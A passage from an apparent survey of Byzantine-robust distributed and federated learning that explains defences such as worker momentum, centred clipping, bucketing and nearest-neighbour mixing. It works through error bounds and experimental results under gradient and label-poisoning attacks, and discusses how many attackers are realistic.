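The proof constructs two problems that such an algorithm cannot tell apart. In an example with 1,000 workers, up to 100 may be Byzantine. In the first problem, all the workers are honest, and each gradient is w − 5 with probability 4% and w otherwise. The expected gradient is w − 0.2, so the minimum is at w = 0.2. In the second problem, every honest gradient is exactly w and the minimum is at 0, but about 40 Byzantine workers send w − 5 in each round. Their number varies randomly, just as the number of w − 5 gradients does in the first problem. The server receives about 40 copies of w − 5 and 960 copies of w in both problems, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

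Knowing which worker sent each gradient would settle the question, because every worker sometimes sends w − 5 in the first problem, while only the same 100 workers ever do in the second.

Karimireddy and colleagues say in their introduction that algorithms without memory "will diverge", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that for a fixed μ the error never disappears, but it grows without limit only as μ approaches zero. The opening example behaves the same way, since the loss at w = 0.32/μ is about 0.05/μ above its minimum. Larger mini-batches lower the error by reducing σ², but they cannot eliminate it.

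### Momentum computed by the workers

The reply that most later researchers adopted is simpler than keeping a list of suspects. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients, called momentum:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

where β is a number below 1, often 0.9. The server applies its aggregation rule to these averages.

A gradient from k rounds ago has the weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance in the average is the sum of the squared weights times σ², which comes to

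σ² · (1 − β) / (1 + β)

For β = 0.9 this is σ²/19, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.23 of its original size, as if each worker had used a mini-batch 19 times as large. Karimireddy and colleagues use the rougher factor of 1 − β for the variance, which would give σ²/10.

In the opening example, the true gradient is 0.1 and the honest momentums have a standard deviation of 0.23. The Byzantine workers can still push the median to the 37.5th percentile of the honest momentums, but that is now only 0.32 × 0.23 ≈ 0.07 below the mean. The median is about +0.03, so the server moves the parameter in the right direction.

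The workers have to do the averaging, because if the server averaged its own outputs over time, they would all be near −0.22 and their average would still have the wrong sign.

A momentum of 0.9 only postpones the problem, because the sign reverses again once the true gradient falls below 0.07. For a gradient of 0.01, β would have to be above 0.998. Such a momentum reacts slowly, since the average age of the gradients in it is about 500 rounds, compared with nine for β = 0.9. The parameters must hardly move in that time, or the old gradients will be misleading. In Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, 1 − β is therefore proportional to the step size, and both shrink as the planned number of rounds T increases. The average squared length of the true gradient then falls at least as fast as

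σ · √((1/n + δ)/T)

up to constants. Unlike the error of a rule without memory, this tends to zero. With 25 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the formula implies six times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

The theorem requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. Chen and colleagues had allowed a different set in each round, and Karimireddy and colleagues state that convergence is then impossible for any algorithm. Whether that holds seems to depend on what the attacker controls. If it can change the messages of a new set of workers in every round but not their stored momentum, the workers that are honest in a given round still send correct averages. If it can also corrupt the stored momentum, a worker's averages remain wrong after the attacker releases it. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that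 a worker cannot return under a new name.

They combined momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from its previous output v and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

A worker whose message is within a distance τ of v has its normal influence, and any other worker can move the output by at most τ/n. In the earlier example, the five honest values were 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4, and the two Byzantine values were both 10. With v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the honest differences add up to 0.15 and each Byzantine worker contributes 0.5. The output is 1 + 1.15/7, or about 1.16, which is close to the median of 1.15.

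One reason for the new rule was that median-like rules can fail without any attack. Karimireddy and colleagues made a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. They trained on it with 16 honest workers, each using one image per round. The median, the geometric median and Krum never got past 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they treated the gradients from all other digits as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

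In their main test, 25 workers trained a network on CIFAR-10 under four attacks, including both attacks from 2019. Five of the workers were Byzantine, except under the attack of Xie and colleagues, where 11 were. Momentum generally helped every aggregation rule, and centred clipping with momentum performed nearly as well under the two 2019 attacks as training without attackers. The researchers say only that they ran each experiment at least twice, so small differences between the rules mean little.

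### Extending momentum to other rules

In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues credit El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with first observing, in experiments published in 2021, that worker momentum helps against both 2019 attacks. They also criticise centred clipping because its proof covers only Byzantine fractions below 1/9.7, about 10%, and because the server has to know the variance of the gradients to choose τ.

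Their own theorem holds for any f below n/2. It assumes a smooth loss and unbiased gradients with bounded variance, which are standard assumptions even without Byzantine workers. It also requires that the distance between the aggregation rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest vectors, for some fixed λ. The proof shows that the honest momentums move closer together as training proceeds, which leaves the attackers less and less room to shift the output.

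Many older rules meet this condition, including the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum. For 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, and a large model, Farhadkhani and colleagues' formulas give λ = 2.1 for the geometric median, 2.3 for the Krum variant, 3.2 for the trimmed mean and 5.3 for the coordinate-wise median. No rule can have a λ below 0.43. The rule that comes closest, at 0.86, averages the group of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues had rejected that kind of search because the number of groups grows exponentially. The formulas are upper limits, so they do not establish which practical rule is best.

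Farhadkhani and colleagues tested robust rules combined with worker momentum on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 under four attacks. Training went best with both, and some attacks succeeded when either was missing. The rules of 2017 and 2018 were therefore still useful, but they needed inputs with less noise than in the original papers.

### Recent defences and a newer attack

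Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adapts worker momentum to practical constraints. One constraint is that workers such as phones are not always available. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and five random workers take part in each round, the Byzantine workers form a majority in about 5% of rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) extends worker momentum to this situation by having the server reuse absent workers' last messages.

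Another constraint is the bandwidth needed to send d numbers in every round. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) combines robust aggregation with workers that send only a random selection of components. Its experiments use the two attacks from 2019, adapted so that Byzantine workers alter only the components they send. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) tests a related method on the same two attacks and on two simpler ones, reversed signs and wrong labels. Results are comparable because the 2019 attacks are still standard tests seven years later, but a defence that passes them may still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works.

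*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) includes an attack that is closer to this threat. The defence takes the geometric median of the workers' momentums and uses it with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the momentum before each step. In the image experiments, the server first averages the messages in random pairs. The attackers measure their shifts against the spread of the honest momentums, which is smaller than the spread of the gradients. In the newer attack, they also test four messages on the aggregation rule before choosing one, and learn from these tests how the server will pair the workers. The experiments have 20 honest workers and five additional messages. For comparison, the researchers train with the five messages set to the honest mean, so that any difference is due to their content and not their number.

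Momentum can only remove noise that changes from round to round. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a bounded error, where the bound also depends on how much the honest workers' expected gradients differ. Averaging over time does not shrink those differences, so attackers can still send malicious gradients that stay within them.

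## When honest workers hold different data

Robust rules can fail even when nobody attacks. Suppose 11 honest workers train a one-parameter model, and their data differ so much that six compute a gradient of −1 and five compute +2. Each worker uses all its local data, so the gradients contain no noise that larger mini-batches or momentum could remove.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Mean | +0.36 |
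| Trimmed mean, dropping three values at each end | +0.20 |
| Multi-Krum with f = 3 and m = 8 | −0.25 |
| Median | −1 |
| Krum with f = 3 | −1 |

The mean is positive, so the server should lower the parameter, but the last three rules make it raise the parameter. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its six nearest neighbours and picks the value with the lowest total. For a worker at −1, five of those neighbours have the same value and one is at +2, which gives a score of 9. For a worker at +2, two of the six are at −1, so the score is 18 and Krum picks −1.

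Further training does not correct the error. The gradients above would be those at w = 0 if six workers had the loss (w − 1)²/2 and five had (w + 2)²/2. The average loss is lowest at w = −0.36. Training with the median or Krum instead ends at w = 1, the best setting for the six workers, and the data of the other five have no effect on the result.

A robust rule has to limit the influence of every group of fewer than half the workers, because any such group could be Byzantine. With i.i.d. data this adds little error, since the majority's and minority's gradients estimate the same quantity. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, and with i.i.d. data that standard deviation shrinks as each worker receives more data. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.49 however much data the workers hold, and the median's error of 1.36 is close to that limit.

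### Rare digits and copied gradients

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who proved that robust training needs memory, also studied this problem. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020, published at a conference in 2022), they reproduced the failure on MNIST using only honest workers (20 according to the main text, 24 according to the appendix). They made each digit about half as common as the one before, sorted the images by digit and gave each worker an equal, consecutive section of the sorted list. As a result, about half of the workers had only the most common digit.

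When the researchers shuffled the images among the workers, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. On the sorted data, averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The two most common digits make up about 75% of the images and the three most common about 87.5%, so the models trained with these last three rules had learned little beyond the most common digits. Larger mini-batches would not help, because a worker that holds only zeros computes gradients only for zeros, however large its sample is.

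Byzantine workers can create such an imbalance where none exists. In the mimic attack, named by Karimireddy and colleagues, the Byzantine workers all copy the gradient of one honest worker in every round. To choose that worker, they spend roughly the first pass through the data finding the direction in which the honest gradients vary most, then pick the worker that lies furthest along it. The server cannot filter out the copies without also filtering out the original.

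The test used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and data in which every digit was equally common. The attack did little harm when the data was shuffled. When the data was sorted, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median. It stayed at 92.7% with averaging, because the five copies only raise the target worker's weight in the average from 1/25 to 6/25.

### Bucketing

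The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed makes the vectors more alike before the server compares them. In each round, the server

- shuffles the n vectors at random
- divides them into buckets of s vectors each, with a smaller last bucket if necessary
- averages the vectors in each bucket
- applies a robust rule to the averages.

In the opening example, s = 2 gives five pairs and one bucket with a single vector. A pair with one worker from each group averages 0.5. The median of the six bucket averages is 0.5 in 87% of shuffles and −0.25 in the rest. Over many rounds, the median averages about 0.40, close to the true mean of 0.36.

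Bucketing resembles the batches of Chen and colleagues, except that the server draws new buckets in every round. Averaging in buckets of s vectors divides the variance of the honest vectors by s but, as with batches, can also multiply the Byzantine fraction by s. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, buckets of two leave at most five bad buckets out of 13, while buckets of three could leave five bad ones out of nine, which is a majority.

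The table gives accuracies on the sorted data, with and without bucketing in pairs. The mimic tests ran for 600 rounds and the others for 4,500, so the highest attainable accuracy differs between the two pairs of columns.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
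| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helps every rule that had a problem, but Krum still performs far worse than the others under attack. The theorem for Krum with bucketing applies only when fewer than a quarter of the buckets are bad, and here close to 40% can be. Centred clipping works well even without bucketing, probably because most honest vectors lie within its clipping radius, so it is nearly an average. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it in practice, although the right radius depends on the spread of the honest gradients, which is not available to the server.

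### Why some error is unavoidable

An honest worker with unusual data can send exactly what an attacker would send. Suppose up to three of the workers in the opening example may be Byzantine. The honest mean is +0.88 if three of the workers at −1 are Byzantine, but −0.25 if three of those at +2 are. The server receives the same 11 numbers in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to raise or lower the parameter.

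The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much the honest workers differ. The usual measure is gradient dissimilarity, a number G such that, at every setting of the parameters,

( the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest workers ) ≤ G²

where gᵢ is worker i's gradient over all its local data and ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients.

Suppose two of ten workers may be Byzantine. The first two have the loss (w + 4)²/2, the next six have w²/2 and the last two have (w − 4)²/2. If the last two are Byzantine, the average honest loss is lowest at w = −1, and if the first two are, it is lowest at w = +1. Any answer is therefore off by at least 1 in one of the two cases. In both cases the honest gradients have a mean squared deviation of 3 from their average, so G² = 3, and the squared error in the worse case is at least G²/3.

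The same calculation works for any n and f. Let the outer groups have f workers each, at a distance z from the middle group, and let p = f/(n − f) be the share of honest workers in the honest outer group. Then G² = p(1 − p)z², and the two possible minima lie at −pz and +pz. For losses of this shape, the gradient equals the distance from the minimum, so its square is at least

p²z² = G² · p/(1 − p) = G² · f/(n − 2f)

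in one of the two cases. This is never less than δG². Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of order δG² for every algorithm, and one of order δG²/μ for the excess loss when the loss is strongly convex with constant μ. Su and Vaidya had already shown in 2015 that exact minimisation is impossible for agents with different costs, and the newer bound adds how large the error must be. More rounds or more memory cannot reduce it, because the workers in the example already send exact gradients and never change their behaviour.

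The one exception is when a single setting of the parameters minimizes every honest worker's loss. All the honest gradients vanish there, so any Byzantine vector of noticeable size stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then reaches the minimum if the mean squared deviation of the honest gradients is at most B² · ‖ḡ‖² and B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. For c = 1 and 10% Byzantine workers, B² must be below 0.17.

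They argue that large neural networks typically come close to this situation because such networks can fit all the data. They also measured a smaller B² when they enlarged their network. The condition is similar to the redundancy that Gupta and Vaidya found necessary for exact minimisation. The condition seems plausible for images of digits, but it fails if two honest workers attach different labels to the same input.

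### What the robustness coefficient measures

The robustness coefficient κ, which earlier served to compare Krum with Multi-Krum, comes from work on this problem. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced it to limit a rule's squared error to κ times the spread of the honest gradients. It is useful here because κ and G together determine how well training can do. Suppose the workers send full local gradients, the loss is smooth with constant L, and the server uses steps of size 1/L. After T rounds, the server returns the parameters from the round with the smallest aggregated gradient. At those parameters,

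‖ḡ‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (initial loss − lowest loss) / T

Only the second term disappears as the number of rounds grows. A rule can match the lower bound only if its κ is of order f/n.

Let r = f/(n − 2f), the lowest κ that any rule can have. Allouah and colleagues prove these upper limits:

- coordinate-wise trimmed mean: κ ≤ 6r(1 + r)
- Krum: κ ≤ 6(1 + r)
- geometric median: κ ≤ 4(1 + r)².

When few workers are Byzantine, r is close to 0. The trimmed mean's limit shrinks with r, but Krum's stays above 6 and the geometric median's stays above 4. The coordinate-wise median has the same weakness as the geometric median.

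Examples show that this is not just the result of a loose proof. In the opening example, the median's squared error is 0.83 times the spread, although no worker is Byzantine. Bareilles and colleagues use a similar split, with slightly fewer than half of the vectors at 1 and the rest at 0, to prove that Krum's coefficient is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n. With one Byzantine worker out of 100, this lower bound is 0.98, about 96 times the lowest possible coefficient.

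### Nearest-neighbour mixing

To repair such rules, Allouah and colleagues proposed another way to make the vectors more alike. The server replaces each of the n vectors with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. This method doesn't shuffle the vectors or change their number.

In the opening example with f = 3, each value is replaced by the average of the eight values nearest to it. For a worker at −1, those are six values of −1 and two of +2, which average −0.25. For a worker at +2, the average is +0.88. The median and Krum now return −0.25 instead of −1, so the error falls from 1.36 to 0.61, but the sign is still wrong. With f = 1, the mixed values would be 0.2 and 0.5, and the median would return 0.2. With f = 0, every mixed value equals the mean.

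If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

which is of order f/n for any rule whose κ stays bounded. Allouah and colleagues therefore describe the combination as optimal whenever fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. This is true up to a constant factor, but the constant matters. The table applies their formulas to 100 workers.

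| Upper limit on κ | f = 1, alone | f = 1, with mixing | f = 30, alone | f = 30, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.1 | 0.57 | 10.5 | 39.4 |
| Geometric median | 4.1 | 0.41 | 12.3 | 45.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 7.9 | 30.4 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With one Byzantine worker, mixing improves the guarantees for Krum and the geometric median about tenfold, but with 30 it makes all three guarantees almost four times worse. The factor 8f/(n − f) alone exceeds 1 when more than a ninth of the workers are Byzantine.

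The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest workers very different mixtures of digits. All the workers used momentum. The Byzantine workers tried five attacks: tuned versions of the two 2019 attacks, reversed signs, wrong labels and mimicry. The table shows the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage, averaged over five runs. Plain averaging without an attack reached 98.0%.

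| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gives every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but not its highest accuracy under every attack. Against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The setting also puts bucketing at a disadvantage. Grouping 17 workers in pairs makes nine buckets, four of which can be bad, so the trimmed mean has to drop the four highest and four lowest averages. This leaves only the median, which explains the two identical results. All the figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which a server could identify only with reliable test data.

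Even with mixing, the worst attack causes a loss of about 20 points. Better rules might recover some of this loss, since Allouah and colleagues found none that exactly reaches the limit of f/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum with m = n − f does not reach it either, because its coefficient is at least four times the limit when n > 3f. Their upper bound on the coefficient is much higher, about 1.33 for one Byzantine worker out of 100. The bound is still 1 when f = 0 and m = n, even though Multi-Krum is then the average and its true coefficient is 0.

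### A lower breakdown point

A bound G that holds at every setting of the parameters is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from linear regression with two workers. One has the gradient w and the other always has the gradient 0. Their mean squared deviation is w²/4, which grows without limit, so no finite G exists. They therefore allow the differences to grow with the gradient:

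( the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest workers ) ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

In the example ḡ = w/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

Under this condition, an honest majority is no longer enough. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

δ < 1/(2 + B²)

For B = 0 this is the familiar 1/2. For B² = 1 it is a third, and for B² = 2 a quarter.

A simplified version of their construction shows where the formula comes from. Eight workers train one parameter, w, and two of them may be Byzantine. The first two workers have the loss w²/2, the next two have (w − z)²/2, and the other four have data irrelevant to w, so their gradient is always 0. If the first two are Byzantine, the honest loss is lowest at w = z. If the next two are Byzantine, it is lowest at w = 0. The server cannot distinguish these cases, and z can be arbitrarily large.

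A quarter of the workers are Byzantine, but they make up half of the workers that report anything about this parameter. In the first case, the honest mean gradient is (w − z)/3 and the mean squared deviation is twice its square, so B² = 2. With n workers, the same construction gives B² = (n − 2f)/f, which is equivalent to δ = 1/(2 + B²). Something similar could happen with a phone keyboard when only a few users type a certain word.

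Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient can still be as large as

(1/4) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples this bound if G stays the same. The more general condition is still useful because it usually allows a much smaller G. When Allouah and colleagues estimated the constants for MNIST, the error bound with B was far lower than the bound with G alone.

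They also tested whether training really breaks down before half of the workers are Byzantine. Ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, trained a logistic regression model on MNIST while one to nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server used mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. Every combination failed when there were four or more Byzantine workers, which is more than a quarter of the total.

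The theorem offers an explanation, but the experiment does not show that a better algorithm would have failed at the same point. The guarantee for a particular rule requires κB² < 1, which is stricter than the general breakdown point unless κ is the lowest possible. With ten Byzantine workers out of 100, the trimmed mean has κ ≤ 0.84, so the theorem covers it only for B² below about 1.2, while the breakdown point would allow any B² below 8.

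### When plain averaging does better

All these limits assume that a Byzantine worker can send any vector. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker attack, in which some workers have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. The paper finds that taking the mean is then more robust than using robust aggregators. Its example is a spam filter in a secure email system, where hostile users can mark spam as harmless but cannot tamper with the software that computes the gradients.

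Wrong labels can do only limited damage if the poisoned workers' gradients always stay within a distance A of the honest mean. When a fraction δ of the workers are poisoned, including their gradients moves the average by at most δA, so the squared error is at most δ²A². Peng and colleagues prove that for softmax regression, a simple classifier, such an A exists however many labels are wrong.

They measure heterogeneity by ξ, the largest distance of any honest gradient from the honest mean. When the workers' data are very different, A and ξ are of the same order, and averaging has an error of order δ²ξ². They prove that no algorithm can do better than this order. This agrees with the earlier bound of δG², because G² is about δξ² when a fraction δ of the honest gradients lie at distance ξ from the mean and the rest lie near it.

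The comparison with robust rules is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Peng and colleagues give the trimmed mean an error of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². Ignoring constants, that is 1.6 times the figure for averaging when 10% of the workers are poisoned, and about six times when 30% are. For centred clipping they give δξ², which is ten times the averaging figure at 10%. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors could rank differently.

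Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Ten workers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one of them either replaced each label y with 9 − y or used the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability.

| Data | Softmax regression on MNIST | Neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Averaging clearly worst | Nearly all rules close to training without an attack |
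| Moderately different | Averaging in the middle, behind two other defences | Averaging among the best |
| One class per worker | Averaging best | Averaging best, trimmed mean fails |

So averaging beats the robust rules mainly when workers hold very different data. On shuffled data it loses for softmax regression, much as it did in the logistic regression test of Yin and colleagues. The setting with one class per worker is also unusual. With ten classes and ten workers, the poisoned worker holds every image of one class, so the model can't learn that class from the other workers under any rule. A robust rule that ignores an honest worker also loses all the correctly labeled data for that worker's class.

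Suppose a twelfth worker joins the opening example. If wrong labels make it send −2, the mean falls from 0.36 to 0.17 but still has the right sign, while the median stays at −1. If it can send −1,000, the mean becomes −83. Averaging is therefore the better choice only if something outside the aggregation rule, such as secure software on the workers, keeps false gradients within bounds.

Changing only the labels is also a narrow form of data poisoning. The limit on A for softmax regression depends on the size of the inputs on all workers, including the poisoned ones, so an attacker who can also change the inputs may raise that limit. Bareilles and colleagues cite research suggesting that poisoned data and malicious gradients are equivalent in some settings, even when training on a single machine. Where that equivalence holds, an attacker who only poisons data can do the same damage as a Byzantine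 worker, and averaging loses its advantage.

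## When the number of attackers is unknown

Most robust rules take f as an input, and the operator has to set it before training. Past failure records can guide the choice for accidental faults but not for attacks. Setting f too low leaves training open to attack, while setting it too high makes the rule discard honest gradients.

### A guess that is too low

Krum adds up distances to n − f − 2 neighbours, the geometric median of means needs at least 2(1 + ε)f batches, and the trimmed mean drops at least f values at each end. The table shows results for different guesses of f in the earlier example, in which five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4 and two Byzantine workers send 10.

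| Server's guess for f | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum, m = n − f | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With a guess of one attacker, the trimmed mean drops only one of the two Byzantine 10s and outputs 2.89 instead of 1.18. If the Byzantine workers sent a million instead of 10, it would output about 200,000. Multi-Krum fails in the same way, because it averages six values and only five are honest.

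Krum does better because it selects one of the submitted vectors. With a guess of 1, it scores each value by the distances to its four nearest neighbours, and every honest value has four honest neighbours. With a guess of 0, it counts five neighbours, so every honest value's score includes the distance to an attacker's 10. Krum then selects 1.4, the honest value closest to the attackers.

The geometric median of means fails suddenly. In the earlier example with 12 workers in six batches, two spoiled batches each averaged 50 and the median was 1.1. If a third Byzantine worker raises another batch's average from 1.2 to 50, the median jumps to 25.5.

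### A guess that is too high

A guess of 3 is more than Krum's guarantee allows for seven workers, but it does little harm in the table because the honest values are close together. The harm is greater when honest workers hold different data, as in the earlier example where all 11 workers are honest, but six send −1 and five send +2.

| Values dropped at each end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
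| Trimmed mean | +0.36 | +0.33 | +0.29 | +0.20 | 0 | −1 |

Trimming removes the same number of values from each group, so the larger group's share of the remaining values grows. A server that guards against four attackers would stop moving the parameter, and one that guards against five would move it in the wrong direction.

A high guess also weakens the guarantees. In Karimireddy and colleagues' definition of a robust aggregator, the squared error is at most proportional to δ, so with δ = 0 the output must equal the honest average. But as Allouah and colleagues note in *Fixing by Mixing*, δ in a later version of this definition is an upper bound on the Byzantine fraction, not the actual fraction, so the guaranteed accuracy depends on the server's guess even if nobody attacks. With 20 workers, the lowest possible robustness coefficient is 0.06 if the server assumes one attacker (f = 1) and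 0.75 if it assumes six (f = 6).

### One person with many devices

Federated learning makes f especially hard to choose because one person may control many of the registered devices, called clients. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker joins under several identities. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that all clients have equal influence, so an attacker with enough false identities can overpower any number of honest clients. According to the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), two false identities were enough in one experiment to make a model read a handwritten 1 as a 7.

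Cao and Gong (2022) note in *MPAF* that an attacker can use free software to emulate many Android phones on one computer and fully control each of them. In a system with 9,000 honest clients, an attacker needs 1,000 emulated phones to control 10% of the total. A limit on the number of attackers therefore limits f only if the server can also verify that each client is a separate device.

### Drawing workers at random

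Large federated systems add a second difficulty, because the server draws only a few clients as workers in each round. Suppose that 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients. On average two of them are malicious, so f = 6 looks generous. But the number varies from round to round, and the probability that it exceeds six is

Σ C(20, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 7, …, 20, ≈ 0.0024

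where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j clients out of 20. This is only 0.24% of rounds, but the probability that it happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9

One such round may ruin the model, because a trimmed mean that drops six values at each end would still include a seventh enormous value in the average. The table shows how the risk falls as f rises.

| Limit f for 20 workers | Chance of exceeding it at least once in 1,000 rounds |
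|---|---|
| 6 | 91% |
| 7 | 34% |
| 8 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.7% |

With 20 workers, Krum allows at most f = 8. With f = 9, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values, so it equals the median. If the server draws 100 workers per round instead, f = 25 keeps the risk of drawing more than f attackers below 1%, so the server has to guard against a quarter of the workers instead of almost half.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general condition. If a fraction δ of all clients is Byzantine, then with probability at least p none of T rounds contains more than f Byzantine workers, provided that f/n lies between δ and 1/2 and

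n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(f/n, δ)

where D(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The number D is small when f/n is close to δ, so a server that wants a tight limit has to draw many clients. The condition also accepts a sample that includes every client, because the number of Byzantine workers then never varies.

For 150 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, and 500 rounds, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues calculate that the server must draw at least 26 clients per round for 99% certainty, and they set f to 11. This is cautious, since an exact calculation shows that f = 9 is enough for a sample of 26. In a separate test with 30 Byzantine clients out of 150, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. The benefit of drawing more clients levels off. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them Byzantine, drawing about a fifth of the clients each round gives an error of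 the best possible order.

Even with the formula, the server must still guess an upper limit on δ for the whole population. Sampling also makes worker momentum less useful, since a client that takes part in only a few rounds has few past gradients to average. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues find that workers can instead reduce noise by taking several small training steps on their own data before replying.

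### How many attackers are realistic

The difficulty would largely disappear if attackers could control only a tiny share of clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is true of production systems. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who manipulate the updates clients send, which requires breaking into the devices. Earlier papers had assumed up to 25% for attacks and up to 50% for defences.

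Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is mainly about cost. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At their estimate of $25 per phone, that would cost over $6 billion, while controlling 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. An attacker could also rent or build a network of hacked phones, but would then have to evade antivirus software and keep up with changes to the app. They add that somebody who could reach a double-digit percentage, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably take over the server too.

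They tested attacks on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters) with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and Purchase (shopping records) with 5,000. The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round. Data poisoners changed labels, and the other attackers trained the model to make more errors, then scaled the resulting update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule would let through. The researchers compared averaging with the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm bounding, which shortens every update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then averages. They give these accuracies for averaging:

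| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% manipulate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence is weak. Two of the three falls in the last column are 9 or 10 points, although they write elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a production system. The FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent, since the results section gives losses of about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from manipulated updates.

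Another problem is that the reported accuracy is the highest reached at any point in training. When the server averages updates, the attackers multiply theirs by a factor such as 10²⁰, which stops all further learning the first time the server draws a malicious client. The reported accuracy is then the best reached before that round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, it has a 92% chance of drawing at least one malicious client. A server that averaged would probably end up with a useless model unless it had saved an earlier copy.

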